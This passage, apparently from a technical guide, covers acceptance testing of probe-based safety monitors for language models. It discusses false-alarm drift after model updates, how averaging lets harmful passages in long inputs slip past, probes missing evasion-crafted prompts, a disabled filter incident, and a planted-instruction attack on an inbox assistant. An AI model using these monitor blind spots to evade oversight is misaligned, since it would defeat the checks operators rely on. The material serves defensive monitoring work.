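| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.0 | 74% | 70% | 0.979 | 0.975 |

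The ratios are averages over the random divisions, so the first is 17.4 rather than 15. In the two-normal model, the changes in the first row correspond to both safe and unsafe scores rising by a little over one standard deviation, much as in the worked example.

Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails closed if its false-alarm rate at least doubles after the model is updated, and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. Monitors failed closed in ten tests and failed open in one, on the chat version of Mistral-7B. Failing open is more worrying because that monitor missed far more harmful prompts after the update, and the only outward sign would have been fewer alarms, which an operator might welcome.

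Eleven failures in 18 tests probably overstates the risk for a typical operator. Eight of them involve a move from a base model, trained only to continue text, to a version trained to follow instructions. Few operators would deploy a monitor on a base model and then make that switch. For most of those updates, Shire and Kim also gave the instruction-tuned model plain text without the chat formatting it expects. Eight of the 16 updates start and end with an instruction-tuned model, and two of those failed, one open and one closed. This count is more relevant, but eight updates to models of at most 9 billion parameters are too few to give a reliable rate.

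The results also depend on details of the monitor and on which safe prompts are used. The monitor for the Llama chat update failed open instead of closed when the probe read the last position of the prompt, rather than averaging over the user's message, and its layer was chosen again. On the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by a factor of only 1.2 on ordinary safe prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous.

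A strict threshold is less robust to model changes than a loose one. In the two-normal model, a rise in scores of 0.3 standard deviations more than doubles a false-alarm rate of 1%, to 2.1%, but raises a rate of 5% only to 8.9%. With thresholds set for 5% instead of 1%, the number of failures in the 18 tests fell from 11 to 6.

A small amount of training can shift a monitor's scores. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on two collections of safety examples. After only 25 training steps on one of the safety collections, PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for the general instructions. More training didn't make the problem worse. They trained each combination only once, so the exact ratios could easily have been different.

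Duan found much larger falls in AUROC than Shire and Kim did. The median change was −0.037 for Duan's LoRA models and about −0.009 for Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, but the choice of layer probably explains part of it. Their main results use the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. In addition, nearly half of Duan's large drops came from the probes for personal information, which Shire and Kim didn't test.

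### Checking the threshold on stored safe prompts

An operator who has kept the safe prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model and compare the scores. Shire and Kim found that two summary numbers, the mean and the standard deviation, account for most of what happens. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the safe scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards. Their two-moment model replaces each old score $s$ with

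$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the results reach the threshold. In other words, it assumes that the update shifts and stretches the distribution of safe scores but keeps its shape.

Shire and Kim registered a test of this model before they had the scores. In 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, the modelled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. This was easy to achieve in most combinations because the rate had hardly moved. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had moved, the model was this close in 77%, compared with 41% for a model that allows only a shift, so changes in spread matter. The model needs the updated scores of the same prompts whose false alarms it reproduces, so it can explain a change in the false-alarm rate but can't forecast one.

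Their practical check calculates the mean and standard deviation from the stored prompts alone and applies a normal curve. If $T$ is the threshold, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

The check reports a problem if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 2.326, and scores on the stored prompts had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update. If the mean is now 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1, the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4.8%. $G$ is then about 4.8, so the check reports a problem.

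Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer, and scored it on safe prompts they had not used in the estimate.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
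| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

"Damaged" means the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or fallen to half or less. The 156 combinations come from only seven updates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if the combinations were independent. The errors also clustered by update. On the update from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, the estimate flagged only about a third of the few damaged layers.

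Counting alarms on the stored prompts is simpler than estimating them and worked about as well. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the operator expects only 10 alarms, and chance can easily make that 7 or 13. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, but it assumes they follow a normal curve far into the tail. Both take almost no extra work once the operator has rerun the prompts, so it makes sense to calculate both.

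### Setting a new threshold

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold from the updated scores of the stored safe prompts, without changing the probe. Shire and Kim tried this in nine tests with a 1% target. The false-alarm rate on other safe prompts, averaged over the random divisions, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Shire and Kim's thresholds sat near the tenth-highest of 1,000 safe scores, so each threshold still has roughly an even chance of exceeding the target false-positive rate. The more cautious order-statistic method would use the fifth-highest score, which would lower detection somewhat.

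The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic for which the operator set the original threshold. Shire and Kim cite *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission, which found that resetting a threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the safe inputs came from the population used to validate it. Unlabelled live traffic is a risky substitute. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold so that the monitor would flag the same share of recent traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% of traffic in the first sample to 5% in the second, the new threshold was far too high, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can add to them can influence the new threshold.

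An operator who realigns a changed model's activations still has to measure false alarms afterwards and may need a new threshold. Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own updates and fine-tuned models, and AUROC stayed high. But with one way of fitting the realignment matrix, the false-alarm rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every test, and with another, in three to six of every nine.

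### Why a correct false-alarm rate says little about detection

The new threshold depends only on safe prompts, so a probe that assigned scores at random would also give 1% false alarms after a reset, and it would catch only 1% of unsafe cases. Suppose an update halves the separation in the two-normal model from 2.5 to 1.25. After resetting the threshold, the operator measures a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, but the detection rate has fallen from 57% to 14%, and testing on any number of safe prompts would not reveal the drop.

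The problem is milder in real updates. The update from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B barely changed the false-alarm rate, so the monitor would have passed a check on safe prompts, but detection fell from 74% to 70%. For the base version of Mistral-7B, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after it with the threshold reset. On a second data set, detection fell from 71% to 63%. In Shire and Kim's other seven tests of resetting the threshold, detection stayed about the same or improved.

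Duan's figures are less reassuring. For the high-stakes probes, the median change in AUROC was only −0.014, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 12 percentage points. For harmful requests, it fell by 10 points. Duan measured detection at the threshold that gave 1% false alarms after the update, so resetting the threshold wouldn't have prevented these losses. The figures are rough because each test set contained at most 150 safe cases, so a 1% limit allowed only one false alarm.

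A good first step is to rerun the labelled unsafe cases from the original acceptance test and compare the results with the earlier ones, which shows which cases the monitor has begun to miss. If the monitor checks the model's own conduct, the operator also has to collect new runs from the updated model. The old cases record the previous model's behaviour, and the updated one may misbehave in new ways or describe its actions differently.

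Both studies mostly used labelled prompts that the model only had to read, so neither covers this situation well. Duan made 12 comparisons with probes that read the model's responses, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts. The sample is small, but it suggests that monitors of a model's own output may be more fragile than the main results indicate.

### Carrying a probe to another model

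Two papers from October 2026 report more encouraging results for reused probes, but they measure success largely by AUROC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, a dataset not used to train the probes.

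This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe activations had turned by 17° to 35°. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so much of a rotation can leave the score unchanged. The size of the angle didn't predict how well the probe worked, so an operator can't use it in place of a test.

The alarms were less stable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Changing the data did more harm than changing the model. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's, even on the base models. Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reusable within these model families but that thresholds must be recalibrated on each new data set.

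Moving a probe between unrelated models is harder, because their activations may differ in length and no number in one has a counterpart in the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each case through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They run the same few hundred anchors through both models. For a case $x$ and an anchor $a_i$, with activations $g(x)$ and $g(a_i)$ joined together from all layers, they calculate the angle

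$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right).$$

The list of angles has one entry per anchor regardless of the model's size, so a probe trained on lists from one model can be applied to lists from another without new labels.

The safety test is closer to real use than the other transfer experiments, because the models wrote the responses themselves and a separate safety model labelled them. On prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, probes trained and tested on the same model had a mean AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.864 for probes carried over from another model. Detection at a 10% false-alarm rate fell much further, from 82% to 64%. The 64% was not measured with a threshold carried over from the first model.

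Probes carried over to new model families performed inconsistently. On Toxic-chat, a collection of real user conversations, carried-over probes had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, almost as good as probes trained on that model. On Gemma-3-12B they had 0.726, compared with 0.869 for probes trained on that model. In a separate task, predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, carried-over probes did little better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B (0.524). A probe trained on that model had 0.787, so the information was present in its activations even though the carried-over probes didn't detect it.

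Anchors look more useful for updates to a single model. After safety fine-tuning of two Qwen2.5 models, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.042. An operator who expects frequent updates might choose an anchored probe, but would still have to check its threshold after each one.

### Which changes need which tests

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. The following rule is a judgement based on these studies, not an established standard.

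| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Same weights, new hardware or serving software | Plant a signal to check the connection, then rerun the stored safe prompts |
| Quantisation or other compression | The same, plus the stored unsafe cases at the deployed threshold |
| New chat formatting or standing instructions | The same as for compression, including safe prompts that sound dangerous |
| Any further training, or a new release of the same model | Reset the threshold if necessary, then measure both rates on separate cases; for monitors of the model's own conduct, use new runs |
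| A different model family | Treat the monitor as new and repeat the whole acceptance test |

Hardware changes are in the top row because Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of graphics processor and found that the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3%. Compression needs more testing than a hardware change, despite Duan's good results, because Duan didn't measure false alarms at the old threshold. Shire and Kim also cite a study in which pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, made a probe raise fewer alarms at a fixed threshold.

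Even a small LoRA add-on counts as further training. Duan's method predicts which monitors an update will damage, so an operator with many monitors can use it to decide which to retest first. All of them still need retesting, because the method could miss some damaged monitors. On kinds of update it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC.

If a monitor fails one of the lighter retests, the operator should repair it and then test it as if the model had been trained further. A new threshold, a realignment matrix or a retrained probe makes it a different monitor, so the final test has to use cases that were not used in the repair. Until the monitor passes, the operator can keep the old model in service or use a text monitor on the new one.

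## Evidence from monitors in commercial use

Outside researchers rarely see the traffic of commercial models, so most evidence on how monitors perform on that traffic comes from the companies that run the models. Google and Anthropic published studies of probes in January 2026. Google's study shows how much a monitor's errors vary with the kind of input, and Anthropic's shows how often a monitor raises an alarm on live traffic.

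### Google's test suite for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers sorted their prompts into groups and kept some groups out of training, threshold setting or both.

| Prompts | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
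|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short safe questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn safe conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary requests | No | No | Yes |
| Long inputs containing an attack request | No | No | Yes |

The hard safe groups test whether a monitor reacts to the subject alone. For example, one safe question is how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. Each multi-turn attack starts innocently and gradually becomes malicious, and is paired with a safe conversation that develops similarly but stays innocent.

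The researchers made the long inputs by surrounding short requests with public code until the inputs approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same harmful requests were in the training data.

Even the groups with "Yes" in every column differ between stages. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used in the later stages came from another. The threshold set contained no coding requests, while the test set contained only coding requests. Users will always send requests the developer did not anticipate, and randomly splitting one collection would have hidden their effect on the monitor. However, the threshold has no statistical guarantee, because the order-statistic method requires calibration and test cases from the same population.

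The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard safe requests a weight of 2. They first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it because the monitors missed too much. For the probe they eventually selected, the change reduced missed multi-turn attacks from 39% to 26% and increased false alarms on short ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. They disclose the change, but anyone running an acceptance test would have to fix the weights before seeing the results.

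### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and each harmless one a score of −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. An input of $n$ tokens with a harmful passage of 20 tokens has an average score of

$$\frac{20 \times 5 - (n-20)}{n} = \frac{120}{n} - 1.$$

At 100 tokens the average is 0.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. At 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9999, almost the same as for an input with no harmful passage.

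Taking the maximum solves this problem, since the highest score is 5 at any length, but it makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others, a safe input of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the harmful passage still scores 5, but a single odd token among nine harmless ones gives only (5 − 9)/10, or −0.4. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works this way, but it learns how much weight to give each token in a window.

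| How the monitor combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

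Training on long inputs worked about as well as changing the rule, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Error rates and the cascade

The next table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor. The published error rates have no intervals, but most match whole-number counts (3.03% is 7 misses in 231), so exact binomial intervals can be calculated. The interval for short ordinary requests uses the listed test-set size of 33,132.

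| Error | Selected probe | 95% interval for the probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.6% to 0.8% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary requests | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short safe security questions | 6.7% | 3% to 12% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, multi-turn safe conversations | 11.5% | 5% to 22% | 19.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 6% to 12% | 8.6% |
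| Misses, long attacks | 3.0% | 1% to 6% | 6.1% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 21% to 32% | 13.5% |

The probe's clearest weakness is multi-turn attacks, possibly because its training data included only 41 of them. The interval for long attacks is probably too narrow, because the researchers inserted harmful requests at three places in the surrounding code and the 231 cases may therefore come from far fewer requests. None of these rates applies to someone trying to avoid detection. The probe missed 42% of one set of prompts written for that purpose.

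Kramár and colleagues plot 95% intervals for the overall weighted error. For probes, the researchers trained each type 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the threshold-setting data. The probe intervals estimate how much the result would change if they repeated this whole process, which helps a developer choose a type of probe. They don't measure how much a particular probe's measured error depends on the limited number of test cases, which an operator needs to know before relying on that probe.

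The cascade sends a case to Flash when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, the probe flags 70, clears 5 and scores 25 between the thresholds. If Flash catches 20 of those 25, the cascade catches 90. Catching all 25 would raise this to 95, the maximum, because the cascade never sends Flash the 5 attacks that the probe cleared.

With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. Another setting did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The 8% figure is uncertain because an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The researchers chose the best setting using the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it is. The test suite also contains far more attacks than ordinary traffic does, so the share sent to Flash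 in actual use could be quite different.

The study tests probes only on what users send to the model, not on the model's responses. It does not test whether a monitor can raise an alarm partway through a response. It also gives no alarm rates from the monitors Google has deployed.

### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

Anthropic's system does monitor responses as the model writes them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that aims to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

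$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

Training a probe to raise alarms partway through a response is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on the shared paragraph, since half of its copies are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving token $t$ a weight in the training loss proportional to $e^{z_t}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. A low score on the opening paragraph of a harmful exchange therefore adds little to the loss,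 while a confident alarm in a safe exchange adds a lot.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

The 0.05% flag rate includes both correct and false alarms, which Cunningham and colleagues don't separate. If nearly all traffic is safe, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is low enough to make review practical. For example, if 1 query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 80% of those, 80 of the 500 flags per million queries would be correct.

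Each query can trigger its own alarm, so someone who sends 100 safe queries could have up to a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system, but the two figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the 0.38% as an increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations, and says the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also give live rates for their own version of the older design and for two intermediate designs.

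| System | Computation compared with the older design | Live queries refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In this fairer comparison, the probe-based system flags about a third less traffic than the older design but slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its main advantage is that it needs much less computation.

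Unlabeled live traffic can't show how much harm a monitor misses, so Cunningham and colleagues measured detection separately. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get harmful answers, and excluded every tester whose work had gone into training. A language model graded the answers against a list of key details. The researchers set each monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe.

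The researchers acknowledge that the 1.4% may be too low, because an alarm at any point in the response counted as a successful defence, even if it came after the harmful details. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did, so the rate among chemists and biologists could be much higher than the overall 0.05%.

Human testers then spent about 1,700 hours on the full system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade without a probe. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement, because at the earlier system's rate, testers would have found one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time.

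The January figures apply to one model and one set of classifiers. In July, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that a newer model had a new classifier that might cause false positives. It is unclear whether that classifier uses a probe, but its false-alarm rate must be measured separately either way.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

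People can't read and label millions of live conversations, so companies often use a stronger AI classifier's verdicts as reference labels. Anthropic's self-assessment system, in use since June 2026, illustrates what percentages calculated from these labels mean.

Self-assessment uses a written report from Claude instead of a probe. After Claude responds, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude briefly assesses the conversation: whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this verdict. The conversation is already in the model's working memory, so the assessment takes little extra compute.

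In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those marked high priority. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes, so the share of harmful conversations detected may differ.

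Suppose the stronger classifier flags 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations and no harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 700, or 546. It may also flag any number of the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The low end is more likely if both systems tend to miss the same conversations. Any of the 300 that self-assessment flags would also count as false alarms.

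According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude learned from example assessments written by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The two systems may well make similar mistakes. In a comparison of four model sizes cited in the report, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Larger models probably judge conversations better, but if the reference labels come from a model like Claude Mythos Preview, some of the rise may reflect a greater ability to imitate it.

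Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. This finding doesn't show how much harm all of those methods missed.

### Estimating misses from unflagged traffic

An operator can estimate the misses by drawing a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm and having people read them. If $U$ conversations raised no alarm and reviewers find nothing harmful in a sample of $n$, the 3/$n$ bound limits the number of misses to about $3U/n$, with 95% confidence. If reviewers have also confirmed $C$ correct alarms, the detection rate $D$ satisfies

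$$D \ge \frac{C}{C + 3U/n}.$$

If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, ten million conversations contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 800 and misses 200. The operator knows about the 800 but has to look for the other 200 by sampling from nearly 10 million unflagged conversations.

| Unflagged conversations read | Chance that none is harmful | Most misses compatible with finding none | Detection rate is at least |
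|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 30,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 3,000 | 21% |
| 50,000 | 37% | 600 | 57% |
| 150,000 | 5% | 200 | 80% |

An operator who read 1,000 conversations here would almost certainly find no harmful ones, and that result would be compatible with a detection rate of 3%. Confirming the true rate of 80% would take 150,000 conversations with no harmful ones among them, but a sample that large would contain three on average. The operator would then have to use a wider bound or read more conversations.

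Even rare labelling errors matter at these rates. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 10,000 safe conversations as harmful, they will report about 15 false finds in the sample of 150,000, in addition to the three real ones, so a second person should check every find. Overlooked cases are harder to correct. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful conversations they read, the bound on misses doubles.

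Sampling more heavily where misses are likely saves work. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the obvious place to start is the traffic that the probe escalates and the second stage clears, which would be about 545,000 of every ten million queries. The operator samples this group and the rest separately, multiplies the share of harmful cases found in each group by that group's size, and adds the results. This can give a good estimate of the second stage's misses after reading a few thousand samples. It doesn't help with harmful conversations that the probe never escalated, which are still scattered among more than nine million others.

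There is no well-known case of a developer publishing the results of such a sample. The closest is a review that Anthropic carried out after a fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the review, based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and their logging, which affected about 133 million exchanges with contractors. A planted signal is meant to expose this kind of fault, in which a monitor is disconnected.

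Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during that time. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The review used another monitor, Sonnet 5, to search the exchanges, and the random selection covered only transcripts from deliberate tests. By The Next Web's account, nobody read a random sample of the exchanges Sonnet 5 didn't flag, so we don't know how many harmful ones it missed. The review also can't show how much the filters would have missed, because they weren't running. Even if staff had read 1,000 of the unflagged exchanges and found nothing, that result would have been compatible with up to about 400,000 harmful ones.

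### What outsiders can check

An outsider can rerun the prompts on an open-weight model, read its activations, retrain the probe and change the threshold. Cooney and colleagues used public code and data to find a threshold calculated from the wrong scores, and Gao used them to find requests that appeared in both the training and test sets. Outsiders could not find the same mistakes in Google's or Anthropic's commercial monitors, because the activations, probe weights and most of the test prompts are private.

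Outsiders can still check published numbers against one another, which reveals the 8% and 3% for Google's cascade. They can also send harmless prompts to a commercial model and count refusals. But a refusal may come from the model's own training, the probe or the second classifier, and a monitor that only records its verdicts gives no visible response. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI have tried to break versions of Anthropic's system, but such tests find weaknesses and don't measure detection rates on live traffic. Companies also withhold some details for security reasons, which Anthropic cites for the redactions in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

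Outsiders can check every part of a test on an open-weight model except how the monitor handles a company's real traffic. Kramár and colleagues repeated part of their study on the open-weight model Gemma-2 9B, using public data sets in which training and test cases came from the same sources. A probe that takes a learned weighted average over the whole input was among the best, with a median AUROC of 0.98. On Gemini, the same type of probe missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs.

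## Writing the test plan and the report

An acceptance test needs a plan, which the team finishes before it sees any results, and a report that compares the results with the plan. A hypothetical company, for example, has an assistant that runs on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and handles staff inboxes. The assistant opens emails, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations, and it can send messages and book rooms. Anyone who can add text to something it reads can plant an instruction, such as a request to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The company has trained a linear probe to raise an alarm before the assistant carries out such an instruction, and must decide whether to rely on the probe.

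### Gao's eight fields

Gao argues that a probe's score doesn't count as an alarm until the tester has specified the eight fields of an "Operational Validity Contract". If the tester later changes a field, the old result no longer applies unless there is reason to think the change makes no difference. The company fills in the fields as follows.

| Field | Entry in the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Target: what the monitor should detect | The assistant carries out a planted instruction, according to its log of actions |
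| Visible information: what a text monitor could read at the same moment | The company's standing instructions and everything the assistant has read or written so far |
| Identity: what may not appear in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets | The user's task and the wording of the attack |
| Timing: when the monitor takes its reading | After the assistant reads outside text and before its next action |
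| Alarm unit: what one alarm counts against | One task, attempted once, however many alarms it raises |
| Comparator: what the probe has to beat | The company's existing text filter, with its threshold set in the same way |
| Calibration: where the threshold comes from | 300 ordinary tasks drawn at random from recent traffic |
| Cost: what alarms and monitoring may use up | 20 false alarms a week and a tenth of a second per action |

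The assistant handles about 400 tasks a week, so a limit of 20 false alarms a week is 5% of tasks. The timing entry also determines what counts as a detection, because an alarm raised after the invoices have been sent is a miss.

The target does not classify runs in which the assistant reads a planted instruction and ignores it. The company decides to report these runs separately, because an alarm on one of them is not a detection under this target, but the reviewer might still want to know about the attempted attack.

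Some reporting standards are broader. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about the benchmark, the run and the model, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how developers report evaluations. Gao's contract has the narrower purpose of settling how strong a claim one test of one alarm can support.

### Three levels of claim

The weakest of Gao's three claims is that the information is accessible. To make this claim, a tester fixes the probe in advance and shows that its AUROC on new cases is better than chance.

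The next claim is that the probe adds predictive value. To support this claim, the probe has to outperform a capable text monitor that reads the same information at the same moment, and the confidence interval for the gain has to lie above zero. Gao calls this value "restricted" because it holds only relative to the text monitor the tester used.

The strongest claim is that the alarm policy is valid. It requires everything above, plus a threshold certified on separate safe units, a false-alarm rate on the test cases that is within the limit, a minimum detection rate, and a minimum number of test cases. The tester must choose both minimums beforehand.

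Gao's claim-checking program returns the strongest claim that the evidence supports, and any missing item lowers the claim. In Gao's own four settings, the high-stakes and refusal monitors reached the second level, and the AgentDojo and browser monitors reached only the first. Gao had not fixed a minimum number of test cases in advance for the high-stakes and refusal monitors, so they could not have reached the third level however many cases they caught.

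The program requires a monitor to pass the second level before it can reach the third, so a probe that only matches a text monitor would never qualify, even at a thousandth of the cost. That seems too strict for a team that only wants to save money. Such a team could instead decide beforehand how much worse than the text monitor the probe may be. The invented company keeps Gao's rule because it already pays for a text filter and wants the probe to catch attacks that the filter misses.

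None of the levels covers whether acting on an alarm helps. Gao cites a study in which a critic predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but its interventions could make the agents less successful.

### A separate table for mechanism tests

The plan begins with mechanism tests, which support none of the three claims because the assistant doesn't misbehave in them. The company plans seven, one for each fault that a planted signal can expose, from a wrong layer to an alarm that reaches nobody. The results go in a separate table that lists a pass or a fail for each test, with no percentage.

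The company must never average these passes with live detection rates. Suppose the monitor catches all 200 strong signals that the company plants, but only 58 of 100 live attacks. The pooled rate is 258 out of 300, or 86%, which comfortably exceeds a target of 80% even though the live rate is only 58%. The company could bring the pooled rate as close to 100% as it liked by planting more strong signals.

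Shire and Kim kept the two apart in their study of model updates. They sorted their 107 predictions into those that the data could have contradicted and those that were true by definition or only checked that a step had worked. Overall, 69 of the 107 held (64%), compared with 52 of the 86 that the data could have contradicted (60%). The gap is small because only 21 predictions were of the other kind, but a team could widen it by adding more of those.

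### Pass criteria, sample sizes and stopping rules

| Criterion | Invented plan |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The ninth-highest score among the 300 calibration tasks |
| False alarms | On no more than 15 of 300 new ordinary tasks |
| Detection | On at least 87 of 100 tasks in which the assistant carries out a planted instruction |
| Added value | More attacks caught than with the text filter, with a 95% interval for the difference above zero |
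| Calendar invitations | A separate threshold for a 5% limit, if at least 59 calibration tasks involve an invitation |
| Harmless instructions | 100 tasks with a harmless instruction where an attack would be; no pass mark |

The order-statistic method, with a 5% limit and 95% confidence, gives the ninth-highest score. Catching 87 of 100 attacks shows with the same confidence that the true detection rate is at least 80%. The false-alarm criterion checks for mismatch between calibration and test tasks. A correctly calibrated monitor would still fail it about 7% of the time by chance. A team that finds this risk too high should change the number in the plan, because it can't do so afterwards.

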